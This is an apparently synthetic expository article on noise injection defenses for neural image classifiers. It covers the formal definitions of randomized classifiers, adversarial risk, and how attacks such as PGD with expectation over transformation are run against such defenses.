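# Noise Injection as a Defense for Neural Classifiers: Randomizing Inputs, Activations and Weights

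## Neural classifiers, adversarial examples and where noise can enter

A neural classifier is a network of simple arithmetic units that assigns an input, usually an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. It is normally deterministic, so the same image always gets the same label. A noise injection classifier takes such a network, called the base classifier, and adds random numbers to its input, intermediate results or internal parameters each time it makes a prediction. The same image may then get different labels. Since about 2017, researchers have proposed this as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make the network err.

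### From an image to a label

A network computes in layers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, write a classifier with $L$ layers as

$$f(x) = \phi_L(\theta_L, \phi_{L-1}(\theta_{L-1}, \dots \phi_2(\theta_2, \phi_1(\theta_1, x)))).$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of numbers, $\theta_i$ are the weights of layer $i$, and $\phi_i$ is the function the layer computes with them. Typically a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the next layer's input. The last layer produces one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class has a low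 score, and the weights stay fixed afterwards.

For example, suppose a network with two hidden units receives an image of two gray pixels with brightness 0.55 and 0.45, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first unit computes twice the left pixel minus the right one, which is 0.65. The second computes twice the right pixel minus the left one, which is 0.35. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the last layer passes them on as the scores for "cat" and "dog", the network classifies the image as a cat.

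### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered almost imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them. Such changes made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. They also found that random noise did much less damage than adversarial changes on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly, whereas adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

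A network can tolerate heavy random noise yet misclassify an input after a tiny, deliberately chosen change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this weakness to the way small changes add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$, and an attacker shifts each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum. The sum then grows by $\epsilon m n$. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of the contributions cancel, and for weights of equal magnitude the typical change is only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For a 32 by 32 color image, which has 3,072 input values, the attacker's change to the sum is about 55 times as large as the typical random one.

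The two-pixel image shows the mechanism, although the attacker has only two pixel changes to combine. Lowering the left pixel by 0.06 and raising the right one by 0.06 brings them to 0.49 and 0.51. The scores become 0.47 for cat and 0.53 for dog, so the label flips from cat to dog.

A change counts as small if it stays within the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an L2 budget allows a large change to a few pixels or a faint change to many. The usual test is on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 color images in ten classes, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so no color value may move by more than 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is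 0.5, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as the weaker threat. A change that uses the full 8/255 on all 3,072 numbers in an image has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

### Attackers, attacks and the standard defense

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, weights and defense. If the classifier is randomized, the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the values sampled at prediction time, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) specify in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be class scores or, in the hardest case, just labels.

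The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the network's error worse. PGD moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has left the budget, and repeats:

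$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the pulling back.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, because a better attack might succeed where the stated one failed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size and the usual loss can badly overstate robustness. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with a third white-box attack and a black-box attack that needs no gradients. Tested on more than 50 published models, including randomized ones, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy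 in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

Adversarial training has held up best of the defenses. At each training step it attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a min-max problem, in which training finds the weights that minimize the loss when the attacker has maximized it. In 2017 their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey of the public leaderboard RobustBench reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.6% on clean (unmodified) images. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right. A noise defense has to outperform adversarial training or improve its results.

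### Three places for the noise

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) lists the input, the activations and the weights as the places where designers add noise at prediction time. One sample of the noise, called a draw, gives one deterministic version of the network. The table shows the two-pixel image passing through the toy network with one draw at each place.

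| Image | Noise in this draw | Score for cat | Score for dog | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (0.55, 0.45) | none | 0.65 | 0.35 | cat |
| Attacked (0.49, 0.51) | none | 0.47 | 0.53 | dog |
| Attacked | input: +0.03 on the left pixel, −0.02 on the right | 0.55 | 0.46 | cat |
| Attacked | activations: +0.10 on the first, −0.05 on the second | 0.57 | 0.48 | cat |
| Attacked | weights: the first unit's weight of 2 becomes 2.2 | 0.57 | 0.53 | cat |

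The effect of noise depends on where it enters the network. Input noise passes through every layer, so the network can amplify or dampen it like any other change to the image. Activation noise enters partway through and doesn't affect the earlier layers. Weight noise is multiplied by the input to that weight. In the table, changing the weight by 0.2 moves the score by 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.1, but the same change would have no effect on a black pixel, whose value is 0.

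All three draws in the table happen to correct the answer, but with their signs reversed the answer remains dog. With Gaussian input noise of standard deviation 0.05 per pixel, the toy network answers "cat" on about 92% of draws for the clean image and about 39% for the attacked one, compared with 100% and 0% for the base classifier. A majority vote over many draws would still label the attacked image dog. So even in this small example the noise lowers clean accuracy, and its benefit depends on how the classifier turns its draws into an answer.

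### Noise in training, at prediction, or in both

Designers can also choose when to add the noise. If they add it only during training, the finished network is deterministic, and the noise affects only its learned weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this as a control experiment on handwritten digits. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of the images altered by their one-step gradient attack. Networks trained on digits with random noise, which changed each pixel by no more than the attack could, misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on attacked images reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Random noise helped so little because, again, the effects of its random signs tend to cancel. It seldom shifts an image in a direction that makes it harder to classify, so the network rarely trains on difficult examples.

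Adding noise only at prediction works on any finished network, but a network that wasn't trained with noise can lose accuracy. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) adds Gaussian noise before every convolution layer (a layer that slides a small grid of weights across the image) of a CIFAR-10 network that normally scores about 92%. With noise only at prediction, accuracy fell to about 20% even without an attack. With noise only in training, the network classified clean images well but failed under smaller attacks than the version with noise in both phases.

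Randomizing a network without retraining it does not always make its accuracy collapse. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each image to a random size and padded it randomly with zeros. Without retraining, the networks still correctly classified between 97.3% and 99.3% of the images they had classified correctly before. Ordinary classifiers already tolerate small shifts and changes of scale, but they have not been trained with Gaussian noise at every layer.

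### How noise became a defense

Before noise was used to defend neural networks against attackers, it was used to regularize them. In the 1990s, researchers added noise during training to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, then removed it once training was over. Sietsma and Dow showed in 1991 that input noise in training could improve performance on new data, and Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved that small input noise acts like a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input. Murray and Edwards (1992) added noise to the weights in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalization and Learning Trajectory*. An (1996) compared several kinds of noise in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* and found input noise the most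 dependable. Nait-Charif and Ito (1998) added noise to the hidden neurons in *Improving the performance of feedforward neural networks by noise injection*. From about 2017, Xie and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and others kept the randomness during prediction as a defense against attackers. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) examines whether noise shaped to resemble adversarial changes protects better than unstructured noise, and *DIGN* (2026) studies how the attacker's gradients differ from one random draw to the next.

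### The attraction and the doubt

Noise at prediction time appealed to researchers because it stops an attacker from testing a perturbation in advance on the exact network that will classify it. With a fixed network, the attacker can check that the perturbation works, but a randomized defender draws the network only after the attacker has committed to a perturbation. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, borrowed this argument from game theory, where a player whose opponent can anticipate any fixed move often does better to randomize. Their method randomly deletes activations in each layer, mostly small ones.

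Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding could produce 12,528 patterns for a single image, and they reasoned that no attacker could feasibly defeat so many at once. In an early test, a strong iterative attack reduced a fixed network's accuracy to 0%, and passing the same images through the random layers raised it to 96.9%. But the attacker did not know the random layers existed, so the test shows that perturbations made for one fixed network are fragile without ruling out others that would survive the randomness.

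In a randomized network the gradient changes with every random draw, so an attack that computes it from a single draw may miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget. The defense then looks more robust than it is. An attacker can largely undo this effect by averaging gradients over many draws. Athalye and colleagues call the effect obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness and found that seven relied on some form of obfuscated gradients. Two of the seven were the random resizing of Xie and colleagues and the random pruning of Dhillon and colleagues, and adapted attacks reduced the accuracy of both to 0%.

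Neither of those two methods adds Gaussian noise to a network trained with it, so their failure does not show that noise injection fails in general. If the original intuition is right and no single perturbation within the budget fools most of the draws, accuracy should stay high however many draws the attacker averages over. If such perturbations do exist for most images, accuracy should fall as the attacker's averaging improves. A classifier may also fall in between, with noise that protects some images and only hides the weakness of others.

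## The formal definition of a noise injection classifier

A noise injection classifier's answer varies with each draw of the noise, so a full description of the classifier must include the probability of every label. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore define noise injection as a random choice among deterministic networks.

### Label probabilities and the loss

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of inputs, $\mathcal{Y}$ a finite set of labels and $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Y})$ the set of probability distributions over those labels. A randomized classifier is a function

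$$\mathbf{h}: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Y}).$$

For an input $x$, $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is a list with one probability per label, and $\mathbf{h}(x)_y$ is the probability of label $y$. The classifier outputs a label sampled according to these probabilities. For the clean two-pixel image with Gaussian input noise, the probabilities are 0.92 for cat and 0.08 for dog.

These probabilities differ from the scores in the network's last layer, even though many networks rescale their scores to add up to 1. A deterministic network that gives "cat" a rescaled score of 0.6 still answers "cat" every time, so its probability of answering "cat" is 1.

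For a deterministic classifier, the 0-1 loss is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong. For a randomized classifier it is the probability of a wrong answer:

$$\ell((x,y),\mathbf{h}) = \mathbb{P}_{\hat{y}\sim\mathbf{h}(x)}(\hat{y} \neq y) = 1 - \mathbf{h}(x)_y.$$

The attack raises the noise injection classifier's loss on the cat image from 0.08 to 0.61, and the base classifier's loss from 0 to 1. A classifier's risk is its average loss over the data, which equals one minus its expected accuracy.

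*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) points out that deterministic classifiers are a special case of randomized ones. They put all the probability on one label, so anything proved for all randomized classifiers also holds for them.

### A set of networks and a way to pick one

The definition so far leaves open where the probabilities come from. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues build them from two ingredients. One is a base hypothesis set $\mathcal{H}_b$, a collection of deterministic classifiers that may be infinite. The other is a probability measure $\mu$ over that set, which specifies how likely each member is. To label an input, the classifier picks a member at random and uses its answer, so

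$$\mathbf{h}_\mu(x)_y = \mathbb{P}_{h\sim\mu}(h(x) = y).$$

Each draw of the noise selects one classifier from the set. For the construction to work, the set of draws that produce a given label must have a well-defined probability. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues ensure this by assuming that a list of real numbers can identify each classifier.

For input noise, let $h_0$ be the base classifier and $\eta$ a random vector of the same shape as the image. One draw gives the classifier

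$$h_\eta(x) = h_0(x + \eta).$$

The base set contains $h_0$ and all its shifted copies, and $\mu$ is the distribution of $\eta$, for example a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel. All members of the set divide the input space into regions of the same shape, and only the position of the regions changes from draw to draw.

For weight noise, let $h_w$ be the network with weights $w$, and let $w_0$ be the trained weights. One draw is $h_{w_0+z}$, where $z$ is a random vector with one entry per weight. These networks share an architecture, but their decision regions can differ in shape as well as position.

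The same construction covers randomized ensembles, which pick at random from a finite list of networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, define one as a classifier that returns $f_i(x)$ with probability $\alpha_i$, where $f_1, \dots, f_M$ are the networks. The designer has to obtain $M$ separate networks and can try to make them fail in different ways, whereas noise injection produces infinitely many variations of a single trained network.

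With four equally likely networks and two classes, the probability of a label can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and it jumps when the input crosses the decision boundary of one network. With Gaussian input noise, the probability changes smoothly with the input. An attacker facing an ensemble can in principle check each subset of networks to see whether a single perturbation fools all of them, but there is no such finite list to check for Gaussian noise.

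### Noise between the layers

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention activation noise but formally define only the input and weight versions. To fill the gap, cut the network in two. Let $f$ be the layers before the noise and $g$ the layers after it, including the final choice of the highest-scoring class, so that $h_0(x) = g(f(x))$. With a noise vector $z$ of the same shape as $f(x)$, one draw is

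$$h_z(x) = g(f(x) + z).$$

Pinot and colleagues had already written noise at layer $i$ in this form in 2019, as had Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). The 2018 paper used it for PixelDP, a defense that can add noise to the image, after the first layer or deeper. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) applies it to vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches before processing it.

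It also fits the construction with a base set and a measure, where the base set contains the functions $h_z$ and $\mu$ is the distribution of $z$. If $f$ leaves the image unchanged, the formula reduces to input noise. A network with noise at many layers, such as the one Liu and colleagues built, needs a noise vector for each of those layers, and a single draw sets all of them.

In the formula, $g$ receives only the noisy activations. But many image networks have skip connections, which carry the output of an early layer directly to a later one. If a skip connection bypasses the noise, the attacker's change can reach the later layers without noise. The network is still a randomized classifier, because one can count the skipped values as part of $f(x)$ and give them zero noise. But PixelDP's robustness guarantee no longer applies, so Lecuyer and colleagues rule out such connections.

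### When noise in one place equals noise in another

The three places for noise overlap more than their separate names suggest. Take a layer that receives a vector $a$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, adds a vector of constants $b$ (the biases) and then applies ReLU. In the first layer, $a$ is the image $x$. Noise added just before the ReLU gives

$$Wx + b + z = Wx + (b + z),$$

so it has exactly the same effect as random biases. Biases are parameters that training sets along with the weights, so this activation noise is also a restricted kind of weight noise. In a convolution layer the match is looser, because one bias serves every position in the image. Independent noise at each position then corresponds to a separate bias for each position, which the original network doesn't have.

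Input noise is also equivalent to bias noise, since $W(x+\eta) + b = Wx + (b + W\eta)$. Here the random biases are correlated, because each unit in the layer receives a weighted sum of the same pixel noise. The noise is largest in the directions that $W$ amplifies most.

Noise on the matrix $W$ itself behaves differently. Suppose each weight gets independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, collected in a matrix $Z$. The layer then computes $Wa + b + Za$, and the noise reaching unit $j$ is $\sum_i Z_{ji}a_i$. Each term has variance $\sigma^2 a_i^2$, and the variances of independent terms add, so

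$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i Z_{ji}a_i\Big) = \sigma^2\sum_i a_i^2 = \sigma^2\|a\|_2^2.$$

*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) gives the more general formula, in which every weight has its own variance. If the noise is Gaussian, the layer's outputs are Gaussian too, so a program can sample the outputs directly instead of the weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that takes 1,000 random numbers per image instead of a million.

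Weight noise on a linear layer therefore acts like activation noise whose level is proportional to the length of the layer's input. In the two-pixel network, weight noise of 0.1 produces noise of about 0.071 in each unit for the cat image, about 0.141 for an all-white image and none for an all-black one.

Kingma and colleagues also show that dropout is a form of correlated weight noise. Dropout multiplies each activation by a random factor, which has the same effect as multiplying all of that activation's outgoing weights by the same factor.

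### Noise that depends on the input

The definitions above all use the same noise distribution for every image, but some defenses let it vary. The random pruning of Dhillon and colleagues mostly deletes small activations, and which activations are small depends on the image. Other designs use a noise level $\sigma(x)$ that varies from image to image.

A classifier whose noise level $\sigma(x)$ depends on the input still maps each input to label probabilities, so the general definition holds. Drawing $\xi$ from a standard Gaussian and using $h_\xi(x) = h_0(x + \sigma(x)\xi)$ keeps a single measure for all inputs. But the members of the base set are no longer shifted copies of $h_0$. The attacker also gains some influence over the noise, because moving the image by $\delta$ can change the spread of the noisy images, whereas with a fixed noise level it only shifts them all by $\delta$.

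Whether the noise depends on the input matters most for proofs of robustness. To prove that no small attack changes the most likely label, we have to compare the noise distribution around the clean image with the one around the attacked image. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found that earlier methods with input-dependent noise had no valid guarantee, because the standard proof assumes that both distributions have the same width.

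The assumption is hard to relax when inputs have many dimensions. The length of a Gaussian noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image averages about $55\sigma$, with a standard deviation of about $0.7\sigma$. Lowering the noise level by 5% shortens the typical vector by almost four standard deviations. The distributions of noisy inputs at the two noise levels therefore barely overlap, even if they have the same center, and in the worst case a base classifier could give one label to inputs at one level and a different label to inputs at the other.

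Súkeník and colleagues calculated how much the noise level can vary between images before the standard proof fails. Suppose the most likely label for a CIFAR-10 image has probability 0.999. With a constant noise level of 0.5, the proof covers every attack with an L2 length of up to 1, and somewhat longer ones. If the noise level may vary, the proof fails for any attacked image whose noise level is below 95.3% of the clean image's. For ImageNet images, which are larger, the limit is 99.4%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) avoids the problem by keeping the noise level constant within each region that a guarantee covers, while letting it differ between regions.

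Weight noise has a milder version of the same problem, because the attacker can change the norm of the layer's input. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image is 0.5, an attack that raises each value by 8/255 increases the noise reaching the first layer's units by about 6%.

### What the attacker knows about the draw

The attacker's aim is to replace the input $x$ with the worst input $x'$ within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Write $B_\epsilon(x)$ for the set of inputs within the budget and $\rho$ for the distribution of the data. The adversarial risk is

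$$R_\epsilon(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\rho}\Big[\sup_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} \big(1 - \mathbf{h}(x')_y\big)\Big].$$

The term inside the supremum is already a probability over all draws, so the attacker chooses one $x'$ for each image before the classifier draws its noise. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who doesn't know the outcome of the draw and cannot influence it.

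The definition also assumes an attacker who always finds the worst point, though a real attack may miss it. The correct label stays $y$ however the attacker moves $x$, so the risk can be exactly zero only if inputs from different classes lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart.

An attacker who knows the draw faces an easier task, because each draw can get its own perturbation. The risk then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\Big[\sup_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathbb{1}\{h(x') \neq y\}\Big],$$

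which is the average adversarial risk of the deterministic networks in the base set. This is never lower than $R_\epsilon(\mathbf{h}_\mu)$, since an attacker who knows the draw can always use the shared perturbation anyway. Suppose half the draws fail only if the attacker brightens the image and the other half only if the attacker darkens it. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, while one who has to commit in advance succeeds half the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player tries to outguess the other's choice of heads or tails.

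*DIGN* compares the two attackers through gradients. For a small L-infinity attack, one perturbation shared across all draws can increase the expected loss by at most about $\epsilon\|\mathbb{E}g\|_1$, where $g$ is the gradient for one draw and $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums the absolute values of the entries. With a separate perturbation for each draw, the average increase is $\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|_1$. If two equally likely draws have gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the average gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the shared perturbation increases the expected loss by about $\epsilon$, half the $2\epsilon$ from separate perturbations. These approximations hold only for small changes, so even when the shared increase is much lower than the separate one, a larger shared perturbation within the budget may still succeed.

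The order of the two operations also means that adversarial risk depends only on the label probabilities at each input, so two classifiers with the same probabilities everywhere have the same risk. Sampling a layer's outputs instead of its weights, as Kingma and colleagues do, therefore leaves the adversarial risk unchanged. But it can change the risk against an attacker who knows the draw, because the individual networks are different functions.

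An attacker who knows nothing about the draw can also submit the same image repeatedly. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if each answer is correct with probability $p$, then $N$ independent answers are all correct with probability $p^N$. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on an image will get through 100 attempts without an error only about 37% of the time, whereas a deterministic classifier that is right once will be right on every attempt. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge this kind of attacker but leave it out, because their risk measures long-run average accuracy. Whether to include it depends on the application. A spam filter that lets one message in a hundred through may be acceptable, but someone trying to evade a malware scanner may need only one success.

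### One draw, an average or a vote

A noise injection classifier's label probabilities depend on how the designer chooses to use its noise draws. Let $s_k(x, z)$ be the score for class $k$ on input $x$ with noise $z$.

Single-draw prediction samples one $z$ and returns the class with the highest score. The definitions above describe this rule, and *DIGN* uses it. The prediction is random, and its error rate on an image $x$ is exactly $1 - \mathbf{h}(x)_y$.

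Averaged prediction samples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and returns

$$\arg\max_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_k(x, z_i).$$

PixelDP's guarantee concerns the expected scores. Nobody can compute these exactly for a deep network, so Lecuyer and colleagues estimate them from $n$ fresh draws of the noise. The prediction is still random for any finite $n$, but it varies less as $n$ grows. With ten classes and scores between 0 and 1, the error bound on these estimates is about 0.17 for 100 draws and 0.017 for 10,000, at 95% confidence. If two classes have nearly equal expected scores, the prediction can still change from one run to the next.

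Majority-vote prediction records the highest-scoring class on each draw and returns the most frequent one. This may not be the class with the highest average score. If "cat" scores 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45 on three draws and "dog" gets the rest, cat has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.4, but dog wins the vote two to one.

A vote over finitely many draws is also random, but a vote over infinitely many draws is deterministic because it always returns the most probable label under $\mathbf{h}(x)$. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, link this idealized classifier to randomized smoothing, which applies the same rule to input noise. In practice, randomized smoothing can only approximate the idealized classifier with a finite vote. Lucas and colleagues found that even with 100 draws per vote, an attacker who kept resubmitting an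 image did better against a classifier that drew fresh noise each time than against one that reused the same noise.

Fixing the seed of the random number generator to reuse the same noise makes any of the three rules deterministic. It also removes the defender's secret under the threat model, since an attacker who learns the seed can attack the exact network used for the prediction.

### A one-dimensional example

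Suppose the input is a single number $x$, and the base classifier outputs 1 if $x > 0$ and 0 otherwise. The data consist of two equally likely points, 0.5 and 1, both correctly labeled 1. The attacker may move each point by up to 0.75, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ and uses single-draw prediction.

The best attack moves each point left by the full 0.75, to −0.25 and 0.25. Without noise, the classifier gets the first point wrong and the second right. With noise, the probability of answering 1 at a position $x'$ is

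$$\mathbb{P}(x' + \eta > 0) = \Phi(x'/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This gives $\Phi(-0.5) = 0.309$ and $\Phi(0.5) = 0.691$. The average is 0.5, exactly as it was without noise. On clean inputs the probabilities are $\Phi(1) = 0.841$ and $\Phi(2) = 0.977$, so the noise lowers average clean accuracy from 1 to about 0.91 and gains nothing under attack.

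The tie comes from the choice of budget, as other budgets show.

| Budget | Accuracy without noise | Point 0.5 with noise | Point 1 with noise | Average with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 1 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.909 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.579 | 0.885 | 0.732 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.691 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.345 | 0.213 |

Noise makes accuracy fall gradually instead of suddenly as an attack pushes a point across the decision boundary. It lowers accuracy on points that the attacker cannot push across the boundary and recovers some accuracy on points that the attacker can. A defense tested only at the largest perturbation budget would look like an improvement, even though the same noise lowers accuracy at smaller budgets.

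Voting over several draws undoes the effect. At a budget of 0.75, a vote over three draws is correct with probability 0.227 on the first point and 0.773 on the second. As the number of draws grows, these probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the vote's prediction converges to the base classifier's, because $\Phi(x/\sigma)$ exceeds one half exactly when $x$ exceeds 0.

Knowing the draw would not help the attacker here. Each draw only moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to $-\eta$, and a full step to the left fools every draw that any allowed step could fool. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that the same holds for any set of two-class networks with parallel decision boundaries. The matching penny gap is then zero, so the random mixture cannot have a lower adversarial risk than the best network in the set. For the mixture to do better, the noise must produce networks that are fooled by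 steps in different directions, which requires inputs with more than one dimension or a base classifier with more than one boundary.

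## How a randomized classifier is attacked and its robustness measured

The adversarial risk defined above assumes an attacker who finds the worst point within the budget. Nobody can compute that point for a deep network, so researchers run an attack and count how often the classifier still labels the resulting images correctly. When the classifier injects noise, the gradients the attack follows change with each noise draw, and the classifier's prediction on the finished image may change too. The same network can look robust or fragile depending on how strong the attack is and how the predictions are scored.

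### Why ordinary PGD underperforms

When PGD attacks a randomized classifier, it computes the gradient at each step on the network produced by one random draw of noise. The next step and the final test each use a new draw, and therefore a different network.

In the earlier example, two equally likely draws have gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. A step on the first draw raises both pixels, and a step on the second raises the left pixel and lowers the right one. Over many steps, the left pixel keeps rising while the right one moves back and forth. In a real image with strong noise, most pixels behave more like the right one, so much of the attack's movement cancels out.

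### Averaging the gradient over many draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the gradient of one draw with an average over several. Athalye and three co-authors introduced it in 2017 to make adversarial examples that survive changes such as a new viewing angle, and Athalye and colleagues then turned it on randomized defenses. Combined with PGD, it works as follows:

1. Start from the clean image or a random point within the budget.
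2. Sample $K$ independent draws of the noise, $z_1, \dots, z_K$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image for each draw, and average the $K$ gradients.
4. Move each pixel by the step size in the direction of the average's sign, then pull back any pixel that has left the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new draws until the loss stops rising.
6. Test the finished image on fresh draws that played no part in the attack.

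As a formula, with $f(x; z)$ for the network under draw $z$, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \nabla_x L(f(x^t; z_k), y)\Big).$$

Averaging gradients over noise draws works because the gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient. The average therefore estimates the gradient of the expected loss, a fixed function that does not depend on any one draw. If the noise level depends on the image, the attacker also has to differentiate through the formula that sets it.

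The attacker wants to raise the probability of a wrong answer, and the expected loss is only a proxy for it. The usual training loss has no upper limit, so an attack can raise its average by increasing the loss on noise draws that already produce a wrong answer, without causing errors on any others. Trying more than one loss is therefore worthwhile.

Steps 5 and 6 guard against overfitting. Xie and colleagues tested their random resizing and padding against an attack on a small, fixed set of patterns. Under this attack, one network kept 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfitted to those patterns, and that sampling new ones throughout the attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

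### How many draws are enough

Let $g_k$ be the gradient for draw $k$, $\bar g$ the mean gradient over all possible draws, and $V = \mathbb{E}\|g_k - \bar g\|_2^2$ the variance of the gradient across draws, added up over all pixels. The expected squared error of an average over $K$ draws is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} (g_k - \bar g)\Big\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\|g_k - \bar g\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j\neq k}\mathbb{E}\langle g_j - \bar g,\, g_k - \bar g\rangle.$$

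The draws are independent and each deviation averages to zero, so every term in the second sum is zero. The first sum has $K$ terms equal to $V$, which leaves $V/K$. The attacker needs four times as many draws to halve the typical length of the error.

Suppose the squared norm of the mean gradient is 1 and $V$ is 49. The averaged gradient then has an expected squared norm of $1 + 49/K$, of which only the 1 comes from the signal.

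| Draws per step ($K$) | Expected squared error | Approximate length of the averaged gradient | Approximate cosine with the true mean | Pixels moved the right way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 7.1 | 0.14 | 56% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.41 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 92% |

The last column assumes Gaussian gradient noise, with signal and noise spread evenly over the pixels. With one draw, a step moves each pixel in the right direction barely more often than chance. With ten draws, the error is still more than twice as long as the signal. By 100 draws, the signal is longer than the error.

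An attack can still work well when its individual steps are poor, because PGD's many steps do some of the averaging. Suppose the attacker uses the same 100 gradients for 100 small single-draw steps. If the mean gradient hardly changes along the way and no pixel reaches the limit of the budget, about 87% of the pixels end up moved in the right direction, compared with 92% for one step that averages 100 draws. With large steps, this averaging breaks down because pixels soon hit the limit and their final positions depend mostly on the last few draws.

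Raising $K$ also helps to separate hidden weakness from real protection, because it shrinks the error $V/K$ but leaves $\bar g$ as it is.

### Gradient obfuscation

Randomness is only one way for a defense to obfuscate gradients, that is, to deprive the attacker of useful gradients while adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of obfuscation, each with its own remedy:

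- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the network rounds its input. The attacker runs the network unchanged but computes the gradient as if a smooth function stood in place of the rounding. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- Stochastic gradients vary with the noise, and EOT averages them.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense feeds the image through a long chain of computations. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the chain.

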